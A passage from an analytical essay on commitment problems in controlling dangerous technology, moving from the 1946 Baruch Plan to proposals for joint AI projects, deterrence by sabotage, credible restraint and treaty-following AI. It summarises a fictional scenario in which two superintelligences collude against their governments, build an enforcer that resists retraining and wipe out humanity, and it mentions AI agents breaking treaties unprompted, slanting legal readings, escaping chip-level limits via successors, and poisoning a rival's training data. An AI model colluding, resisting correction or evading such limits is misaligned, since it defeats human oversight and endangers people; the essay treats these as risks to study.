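### Who would have to go first

The Authority would have started with uranium and thorium, so its staff would have surveyed the Soviet Union for them while the United States was still making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted from the survey and then withdrawn after giving up very little.

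Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made the same objection to President Truman that July. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to negotiate with: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The plan required Moscow to disclose information about both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue.

Zaidi and Dafoe associate the early survey with Baruch, but the Acheson–Lilienthal report had also put raw materials first. Oppenheimer's group left the timing of the other steps to the negotiators because they thought it might determine whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work. They also assured their American readers that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition, which is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet government.

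The oilfield model helps to explain why the order mattered. Suppose again that war destroys a fifth of the benefit, and that the finished agreement gives each country half. The United States has a 60% chance of winning a war now. Finding out where the Soviet plants are would raise its chance by 20 percentage points, and giving up its bombs would lower it by 30. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| First step | US chance of winning after it | US expects from war | USSR expects from war |
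|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union opens its territory | 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| United States gives up its bombs | 30% | 0.24 | 0.56 |

In both cases, the country that has not yet moved expects more from war than the 0.5 it would get by completing the agreement. The other country can foresee this, so it refuses to go first.

Suppose they divide both moves into ten matched steps, with the Soviet Union going first in each. The American chance of winning never rises above 62%. War is therefore never worth more than 0.496 to the United States or 0.4 to the Soviet Union, so neither would do better by fighting than by completing the steps.

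A country can scrap its bombs one at a time, but it can't always reveal information as gradually. A single visit might irreversibly reveal the location of its most important reactor. The United States also had secrets to protect, and the committee that issued the consultants' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) planned to disclose American knowledge in at least four stages. The consultants thought that sharing the theory might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all.

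The United States was also weaker than it looked. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe the real number was about seven. Revealing that number might have weakened the American bargaining position more than any technical disclosure.

### What each side could not promise

Each of the main objections was about a promise that the other side, or the new Authority, could not make credible:

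| Objection | Raised by | Promise that was hard to believe |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would keep its bombs until the end | Soviet Union | That it would disarm after seeing the survey |
| Inspectors would find military sites | Soviet Union | That nobody would use the information for an attack |
| Washington's friends would have a majority | Soviet Union | That the enforcer would be impartial |
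| The United States would have to destroy its bombs before controls were working | United States | That Moscow would not build bombs in secret or exploit its larger army |
| A violator could veto its own punishment | United States | That other countries would enforce the treaty |

The Soviet fear of attack was plausible. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and American planners held back partly because they lacked target locations, which they could have learned from an inspection report.

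The Soviet government also had reason to worry about the majority. Under the December report, the Commission would decide when each stage was complete, and every member except the Soviet Union and Poland had just voted for the plan. Skobeltsyn expected any controlling body to be American in practice. Early in 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the Commission's work had been useful, but that March he said the Soviet Union could not count on the majority's goodwill and would not let the majority control its economy.

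Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. They were right about war, but the Authority would also have made many smaller decisions about mines, reactors and licences, and it could have used these to harm the Soviet economy without a war.

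Abolishing the veto would not have solved the Soviets' main problem either. If the United States had refused to complete the last stage, a majority vote for penalties could not have forced the only country with atomic bombs to give them up, though penalties would have worked against an earlier Soviet breach.

### Did either side mean to agree?

Perhaps neither government wanted an agreement, in which case a better sequence would not have helped. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but does not conclude that they thought an agreement possible or desirable. They had reason to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative, because doing so limited the political advantage Washington could gain from its atomic monopoly.

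Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Some think he wanted a plan with his own name on it, or wanted to protect the United States in case Moscow cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the view that he designed the plan as propaganda. Their own conclusion is that Oppenheimer's group sincerely believed in international control, but that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for show. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study, *The Baruch Plan*, still calls the plan an early, serious attempt at control.

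The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to take the risks the other required. This fits the evidence better than the view that only one side was sincere. Truman told Baruch not to throw away the American gun until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

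On this account, the commitment problem and insincerity are hard to separate, because a government that expects the other side to cheat has little reason to negotiate seriously. But Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and he may have wanted the bomb for its own sake. If he did want it for its own sake, even matched steps would have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or, as one historian has speculated, Stalin's death in 1945.

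Some people wanted to impose the enforcer by military force. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The United States had a motive for preventive war because its power relative to the Soviet Union was declining. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why it did not attack, including a shortage of bombs, a war-weary public and the likelihood that the Soviet army would overrun Europe. American officials also expected their atomic monopoly, and the advantage it gave them, to last much longer than it did.

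### A force that could coerce a great power

Baruch demanded certain punishment but did not propose an army to carry it out. The Acheson–Lilienthal report did not say whether the United Nations should destroy the American bombs or keep them. Some people wanted the UN to use the bombs for policing.

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the American economist Thomas Schelling imagined a world in which the industrial powers had disarmed and an international authority with its own armed force had to keep them disarmed. He did not expect to find an ideal strategy for that force, since even the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union struggled to find one for their own. He left open who would command it, and noted that a distrustful political authority might even appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as Rome did during Hannibal's invasion.

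Schelling also pointed out that some contingencies were too politically sensitive for NATO to plan for. An international force would have this problem all the time, because its main task would be to prepare for war against its own members.

Suppose a former nuclear power expels the inspectors and starts building a bomb. An international force based near the country's reactors might seize them within hours. But the government could surround the force's bases, take the soldiers hostage and capture their weapons. Bases on remote islands would be safer, but troops stationed there would have to fight their way in. An army large enough to occupy a country the size of the Soviet Union could also occupy almost any other, so every member would have reason to fear it.

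An international force armed with nuclear weapons could be much smaller and still threaten a great power. But it is hard to believe that its commander would destroy a city because the government had built an illegal factory. The weapons would also be tempting to seize, since whoever captured them would be the only nuclear power in the world.

An enforcement force would be less threatening if it could wreck a bomb plant from a distance but could not hold territory. Member states could keep enough conventional troops to resist it together, much as the combined strength of the Japanese lords helped to restrain the shogun. It could delay a determined government's rearmament, perhaps repeatedly, but could not make that government let the inspectors back in.

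Delay might not be enough. Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that disarmed countries would still know how to build nuclear weapons and would keep plans to build them quickly. Each would fear that another would finish first, so any serious crisis could turn into a nuclear one. An international force would have to act before a country could carry out its plans.

### What governments accepted instead

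The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the Authority Baruch proposed. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which draws lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency supports this only up to a point. The agency inspects civilian nuclear plants and reports breaches to the Security Council, whose five permanent members all kept their vetoes and their nuclear weapons. Governments accepted the agency partly because it left the strongest states alone, but an AI overseer would most need to restrain those states.

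### Proposals for a single AI project

The AI proposal closest to Baruch's is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. One international organisation would develop the most advanced AI, and its members would prohibit everyone else from doing so. The country with the best AI would give up the most by joining. Its rivals would have to stop their own work before they knew whether the consortium would share its results fairly or whether the leading country had kept a secret project.

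In 2025 Haydn Belfield proposed several institutions instead of one. An international agency would evaluate AI models and approve countries' regulations, and a country would have to accept oversight to buy the best chips. The United States and its allies would run a joint project for the largest training runs. China could fairly object that this repeats the Baruch Plan, under which one side would have opened itself to inspection while the other kept its lead. The agency could punish breaches without an army by withholding chips, but this would work less well as China learned to make better ones.

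*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from deterrence. It predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that could lead to dominance, first with cyberattacks and in extreme cases with missiles. Later agreements could keep data centres vulnerable, and perhaps add off switches under joint control. No state would have to disarm first, and every capable state would in effect have a veto over its rivals' most dangerous projects. But each would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far, so a false alarm could start a war.

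Some proposals would combine an agency with deterrence by concentrating most advanced chips in a few monitored sites that the agency or any member state could shut down. Baruch wanted to remove the veto so that a violator could not block its own punishment, whereas these proposals would let a worried state block the project itself. A state that can shut down the sites has less to fear from going first, provided it notices the danger in time. But its rivals could also threaten a shutdown as blackmail, or seize the sites on their own territory, as Baruch feared states might do with reactors.

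Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic that states can agree to restrain themselves. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it expects others to. On this view, reliable verification would be enough to stop the race. They also warn that a country falling behind might attack its rival's data centres before the system is finished, especially if it thought a cyberattack or conventional strike would not provoke nuclear retaliation.

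Their optimism depends partly on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This looks doubtful, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell models to the public and train them on the same kinds of chips that such a project would use. Even in 1946, when the forbidden activity was easier to recognise, Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have satisfied Washington without Moscow seeing them as a threat to its existence. Technical ways of checking an AI project without exposing its secrets would ease that problem.

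*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity. It adds that the power they give up in arms control is largely symbolic. But the United States and the Soviet Union would both have given up real power under the 1946 plan, as would a state that handed over its most capable AI.

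### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and open talks on control before anyone had a bomb. Neither took his advice. An agreement then would not have required the United States to give up a weapon it already had, though Stalin might still have refused inspections.

In 1946 the American lead in atomic weapons made Moscow speed up its own bomb programme, although *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that a nearly decisive lead will push rivals towards a deal. One explanation is that the lead was not decisive enough, since a handful of bombs could not have defeated the Soviet army and Stalin expected to catch up. A rival with no hope of catching up might be more willing to accept terms, but the leader would then have less reason to offer good ones.

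A joint AI project would also be a rising power, like any enforcer still gaining strength. Members with doubts would have to act before its system could overpower them, and the faster the project advanced, the less time they would have to decide. The members could agree to pause the project at fixed stages so each government could check the system, but every pause would give a secret national project time to catch up.

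## A state with dominant AI that promises restraint

Even if rivals cannot agree on a joint enforcer, a single country may become the overseer by gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Most writers on this possibility have the United States in mind. Other nuclear powers might attack the leading country before its lead became too large to challenge. If they held back, they would then depend on its goodwill. A believable promise of restraint would reduce both dangers, but nobody could punish the country for breaking it.

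### Would rivals attack in time?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would have reason to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, because that state could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms. Since each side knows how the other would respond, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

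The rival would start with covert sabotage. Its spies would find out how the project worked, and then insiders or hackers would corrupt the project's data so that the finished AI performed worse than its makers expected, which they might blame on bad luck. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centres' power and cooling before resorting to missiles. Burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and the rival could sabotage the construction too.

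One cited precedent is the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the case is at least as good an example of a government accepting a dangerous shift in power.

Katzke and Futerman identify only a few ways for a state to race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might try to hide the project, but its electricity use, chip orders and missing researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody can slow down for safety. Spying could keep the rivals level and so make them less inclined to attack, but the leader would then lose its lead. In one war game they cite, countries that fell behind regularly attacked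 the leader, though the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

### Reasons to doubt it

Fearon doubts that AI will give anyone such an advantage. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that it is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. It would have to make possible either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons. The attacker would need to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. (These numbers are illustrative.)

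A country facing a much better missile defence could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon does not think rapid economic growth would be enough either. The American economy is far larger than North Korea's, yet a small nuclear arsenal makes North Korea quite secure against invasion.

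If Fearon is right, no state could become the overseer of other nuclear powers without their consent. The leader in AI would be richer than its rivals but still unable to disarm them, so a preventive war against it would be a mistake. But governments act on what they believe, and they might not believe him. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. That is fair, though a government would find it hard to justify a war over a danger nobody could describe.

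In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Burdette and three co-authors also wrote an article on six ways AI could cause the next big war, "and why it probably won't". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette and these co-authors at one extreme of opinion on the likelihood of preventive war and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other.

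The threat of sabotage may also be less credible than it sounds. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when the other had reached a point that justified a war, because superintelligence would probably emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas the sabotage doctrine requires both to be ready to strike first.

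Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want an understanding that data centres will stay exposed to attack. Which advice is better depends on how AI develops. Well-protected data centres give each side less reason to panic if progress comes in small steps, but a side that expects a sudden leap will want to strike before its rival's data centres are out of reach.

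The danger looked neither imminent nor negligible in late 2026. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they think many officials will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again, especially if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so an AI race also makes a crisis there more dangerous.

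According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US research group IAPS, Chinese spies can probably follow American AI projects closely. But China may not be afraid yet, because a larger share of influential people there than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they might recognise the danger late and have little time to negotiate.

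In the oilfield model, evenly matched states would not fight a preventive war as destructive as a nuclear one unless the rising state will dictate the terms afterwards. A state with a decisive advantage could do that. A government might also hope to destroy a few data centres without starting a nuclear war. Preventive war over AI therefore seems unlikely, but a leading state could not ignore the risk.

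### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. They call such a threat "trampling". They recommend restraint because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

The first obstacle, called the power-shift problem, is an extreme case of the rising state's difficulty in binding itself. A country's good behaviour while other states can still resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Penalties also become less effective. A fine of a trillion dollars would hurt the United States now, but it might hardly matter to an economy that AI had made many times larger.

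Even a sincere government may lose office, or its aims may change while it stays in power. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. In signalling models, a state's "type" is its hidden preferences, which most models treat as fixed. Gaddafi, for example, disarmed under one American president and lost power under a later one. Rivals may also suspect that overwhelming power would make leaders more aggressive, and they can't rule this out by looking at any past government's record.

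### Which costs make a promise believable

The appendices of *Demonstrating Restraint* contain small models of this situation. A leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. Only an aggressive state would gain from overpowering the rival. The leading state can first accept some loss as a sign of good faith. The rival sees whether it does, then either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

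The models are purely algebraic, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an aggressive government gains 10 by trampling its rival, the rival loses 10 if trampled, and each side loses 3 in a preventive war. Without some reassurance, the rival will attack.

Suppose the leading state tries to prove its restraint by spending money it can never recover, which economists call a sunk cost. A restrained government would pay at most 3, since that is what a war would cost it. An aggressive government would pay up to 13, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 10 later by exploiting its rival. The aggressive government can therefore match anything the restrained one would spend, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. This is still true if the payments are spread over later years.

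Tying one's hands, as theorists call it, works differently: the state accepts a penalty that it incurs only if it tramples its rival. A restrained government can accept any penalty, because it never expects to incur it. An aggressive government will accept it too, so the rival still doesn't know which kind it faces. If the penalty is 8, an aggressive government will wait, trample its rival and still come out 2 ahead. If the penalty is at least 10, it gains nothing by trampling, and the rival no longer needs to tell the two kinds apart.

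| Kind of cost | When the leading state pays | What an aggressive government does |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens later | Pays up to 13, then tramples its rival |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | Agrees to pay up to 13, then tramples its rival |
| Tied hands | Only if it tramples | Makes the promise, and keeps it if the penalty is at least 10 |
| Deposit | At once, but recovers it by holding back | Pays the deposit, and holds back if it is at least 10 |

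An aggressive government can reveal that it is aggressive in one situation, by refusing to bind itself to restraint. This happens when it fears that its rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused, and that this would be worse for it than a war now. If the penalty is also above 13, the government would rather face an immediate attack than bind itself, so its refusal leads to the war that everyone was trying to avoid.

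A change of government can undo this restraint. A penalty of 10 deters leaders who value domination at 10, but not successors who value it at 15. The rival loses 10 if such successors come to power and 3 if it fights now, so it will wait only if it puts their chance of coming to power at 30% or less. Suppose each change of government has a 10% chance of bringing them to power. The cumulative risk is 27% over three changes and 34% over four, so the rival could accept a promise that had to last through three changes of government, but not one that had to last through four.

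### Reputation, deposits and weapons that restrain their owner

The simplest way for a state to commit itself to restraint is to promise it publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Reputation matters in most disputes because governments will need each other's cooperation later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest think the state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

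Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise of restraint toward a rival. That loss would not depend on anyone's opinion. Escrow would in effect make the stronger side give hostages, whereas the Tokugawa shogun took hostages from every lord and gave none in return.

If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the country can use without getting it back. For example, the country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and run them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if their owner broke its promise.

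No one knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a deposit that seems enormous before powerful AI arrives may seem small afterwards. The United States might also take it back by force. In the model, if an aggressive government had an even chance of recovering its deposit, the deposit would have to be worth 20 instead of 10. The host could threaten to destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so that the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. But a small country might hesitate to carry out that threat against a superpower.

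The United States could instead limit what its weapons can do. In 1986, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, but those locks restrain individual officers and not the government.

Active shields would reassure rivals only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and rivals were sure that the United States was not also secretly building ordinary weapons. The shield would also need to detect attacks reliably, even though its owner might fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Each side would have reason to argue for a detection test that it secretly knew how to cheat.

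A simpler rule would be harder to cheat. For example, a missile could disable itself whenever it entered a particular country's airspace, which would require only location data. But the missile could not retaliate against that country either, so a government that limited all its missiles this way would lose much of its ability to deter an attack.

Patell and Guest call their third mechanism automatic degradation. If sensors detected an American first strike, they would shut down or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar design. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here they could use their veto only to restore them. Britain, France and Germany triggered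 the mechanism in 2025. The sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic punishment depended on governments being willing to carry it out.

A machine that punished its owner for attacking would not need anyone's cooperation, but an enemy could try to trigger it by faking evidence of an attack. The harsher the punishment, the more certain the United States would want to be that nobody could do this. It would probably ask for a way to cancel the punishment, which an aggressive U.S. government could also use. The United States might also build new systems outside the scheme. Any limit on an AI system, including one built into its chips, has the same problem, because the system may help develop a successor without that limit.

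Any of these measures could also cause alarm. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted strict rules for weapons designed by AI, foreign governments might conclude that it would soon have such weapons. Rivals might also learn that they could extract further concessions by threatening war.

### England after 1688

Rulers have had to make themselves trustworthy before. Seventeenth-century English kings needed to borrow, but no court could make them repay. Charles I forced wealthy subjects to lend to him. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt, mostly to London bankers. Lenders who expected such treatment lent little and charged high interest.

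In 1688 William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, invaded England at the invitation of English politicians, and King James II fled. In 1689 Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary and passed a Bill of Rights that forbade the monarch to raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament's consent. Later laws required Parliament to meet regularly and stopped monarchs from dismissing judges at will.

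The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these changes made the government's promises credible. The king could no longer default alone, because Parliament controlled the taxes that paid the lenders. He also knew that James had been deposed. Parliament had reason to honour the debt because wealthy people who lent to the government were well represented there. The crown and the courts limited what Parliament could do alone.

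North and Weingast's figures show how much more the government could borrow once it had less freedom to break its promises. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during a long war with France, and reached £78 million by 1750. It paid 14% interest on a long-term loan in 1693, 8% on its first loan from the new Bank of England in 1694, and 3% on a loan in 1731.

Other scholars doubt that the constitution was the main reason the government could borrow more cheaply. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after 1688. Rates rose during wars and political crises, and moved with Dutch rates, although the Dutch had not had the same revolution. Gregory Clark looked at returns on land and other private investments and found no sign that the revolution of 1688 had made property safer. David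 Stasavage attributes cheaper borrowing to the Whigs, the party closest to the government's creditors, who held power firmly only after 1715. Growing tax revenue would also have made almost any government a safer borrower.

These findings weaken the claim that a new constitution brought immediate trust, and fit better with the view that lenders waited to see whether the settlement would last. James and his heirs tried several times to regain the throne, and a restored king might have refused to pay William's debts. Still, even in the 1690s, people lent the new government far more than they had lent its predecessors, at a high interest rate to cover the risk. A state about to gain a decisive advantage in AI would not have forty years to earn its rivals' trust, and the rivals could not protect themselves by charging more interest.

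Defeated enemies fared worse than creditors. In October 1691 the last of James's army in Ireland surrendered at Limerick, and most of its soldiers left for France. In return for the surrender, William's side promised Irish Catholics some religious freedom. William and Mary ratified the terms, but in 1697 the Irish Parliament confirmed only a reduced version, and it passed a series of laws against Catholics. Catholics were excluded from that Parliament and no longer had an army to enforce the terms. William was more willing to keep the promise than the legislature that limited his power.

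### Who would check a government with dominant AI?

Patell and Guest propose some measures that resemble the English remedy. Congress could require the president to consult it before attacking another country, and could tighten the rules for reporting covert operations. The military could keep a public record of the rules its AI systems follow and make those rules hard to change. The president could appoint officials with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

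Existing proposals would leave large gaps. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Presidents have also ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without asking Congress for approval, and their lawyers have argued that they did not need it.

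Parliament could restrain William because he needed its money. A president with an army of machines and an economy that ran largely on AI would need fewer soldiers, taxpayers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate with a ruler who breaks the law. Myerson's ruler could make believable promises only to supporters with the power to remove him. Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their own country, which they think would make a coup much more likely.

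Congress would protect Americans if it kept its power over the president, but it answers to American voters and could be as ready as the Irish Parliament was to break a promise to a disarmed enemy. Dividing power makes promises credible mainly to those who receive a share of it. A foreign government would therefore want some power of its own, such as nuclear weapons, control over the deposited chips, or a switch that could shut down the leading state's AI.

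A rival that can punish the overseer for breaking its promise can also threaten it for other reasons, or defy it when it enforces a rule fairly, which is a problem the overseer was supposed to solve. If no rival can punish the overseer, all of them have to rely on its good intentions. A compromise might let several states stop the overseer together but not alone, much as the Japanese lords together could have beaten the shogun. This compromise would fail if the overseer could buy off the states one at a time, or if they could not agree quickly that it had broken its promise.

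### Certainty makes restraint harder to prove

In the illustrative model, the rival waits if it puts the chance of being trampled at 30% or less. Suppose the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and sees a 90% chance that Washington will use that advantage to trample it. American promises and safeguards would then have to lower that estimate to 30%, which would require a great deal of trust between enemies.

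Suppose the rival sees only a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and an 80% chance that the United States would be the one to get it. The risk of being trampled is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. The United States need only persuade its rival that the chance of American aggression is 75% instead of 90%. Even fairly weak measures might achieve that, especially several together. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American project, and a failed attack did not make trampling more likely, the rival would wait as long as the risk was no more than 60%, so it would need no reassurance.

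Rivals may also think an American lead would be temporary. They would then need protection only until they caught up, and a ten-year escrow arrangement might be long enough. Smaller countries with no prospect of catching up would need protection for much longer.

The rivals' uncertainty may not last. With each advance in AI, they would learn more about whether a decisive advantage was possible and who was likely to get it. Measures that had been enough for years could become inadequate within months, leaving no time to negotiate better ones. The United States would therefore do best to adopt the better measures while its rivals were still unsure, although it would see the least need for them then.

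Patell and Guest argue that governments should weigh restraint against the alternatives, but don't claim it is the best strategy. If rivals are very confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to trample them, Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be difficult to make and would probably take both a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the situation they consider realistic, in which rivals have these fears but are unsure, because a promise then only has to make war somewhat less attractive than waiting.

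## An AI enforcer built jointly by rivals

A state with dominant AI would have to persuade its rivals to trust its government. If the rivals built that AI together, they would all have to trust the machine instead of another government's promises. This arrangement comes closest to the enforcer described in bargaining theory, because the AI would exist to carry out an agreement.

### From a treaty to an AI that enforces it

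In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how several powers with advanced AI might form a singleton by treaty. They would save money on arms and avoid the risks of war, but he saw ensuring compliance as a major obstacle. Inspections could reassure each power that the others were not cheating, but they cost money and expose secrets.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, an American and a Chinese superintelligence negotiate a peace treaty for their governments. They then design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones made for it.

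The governments are delighted with Consensus-1, but neither superintelligence is loyal to the government it works for. Consensus-1 is really a bargain between the two superintelligences. It solves the commitment problem between them, but humans are not part of the bargain, and Consensus-1 later wipes them out.

*AI 2027* leaves the design work to machines that nobody can check. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests three ways for rival AIs to check each other. They could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves), or hold the weights in joint custody. With joint custody, for example, each side might keep part of the key needed to change the enforcer, so neither could change it alone.

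The essay does not assume that a jointly built enforcer requires superhuman AI. A billion saintly, human-level AIs might be enough if the alternatives were dire. One reader replied that the argument needs to show AI will improve coordination faster than it raises the risk of someone taking everything. The essay leaves open which will happen faster.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more modest design needs no world authority. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that each state keep its own AI agents but build them to refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. The agents would otherwise follow their government's instructions.

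One reason for rivals to build a joint enforcer is that ordinary AI agents could make states' promises less credible than they are today. According to *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay on the same idea, states and companies act only through their agents, so a party will struggle to get an agreement if it can't show that its agents will carry it out. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and they worry about prosecution. An AI that cared only about serving its government would do none of this. It might even break a treaty without orders because it thought its government would benefit. The other side could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, and would probably assume that it had.

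Suppose a treaty forbids cyberattacks on power grids but allows spying, and an officer tells an AI agent to map the software of a foreign electricity company. A treaty-following agent would first look for any part of the treaty that the task might breach. It would then work out how a lawyer could reasonably read that part, and whether the mapping counts as spying or as the start of an attack. If the text were unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse the task if that chance was higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

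AI systems may soon know enough law for this. Researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary international case, and the judges scored them average to superior. The judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

It is harder to find out how an AI reached its conclusion. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models to identify rules of customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the accepted method correctly but had not used it. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. An American agent and a Chinese agent might therefore each interpret the same treaty in favour of its own government while claiming to follow it.

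A practical answer is to test the agents until every party accepts their rulings, even if nobody can confirm how the agents reach them. People already accept human judges on similar terms. After the tests, each government would still have to check that the other's agents still had the agreed instructions, and that nobody was sending the forbidden work to a department whose agents the treaty did not cover.

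### What a chip could check and block

States could put some of an agreement's rules into the chips that AI runs on. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device that would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip, its memory and a second processor inside a protective enclosure. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys that the device uses to sign its reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.
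2. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that go in and out.
3. Guarantee processors on many chips combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. The statement does not reveal the exact amount or the model's design.
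4. If the parties want more than reports, the processor can enforce rules. It could block a large training run that has no licence, stop training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, or let a model run only on approved chips.
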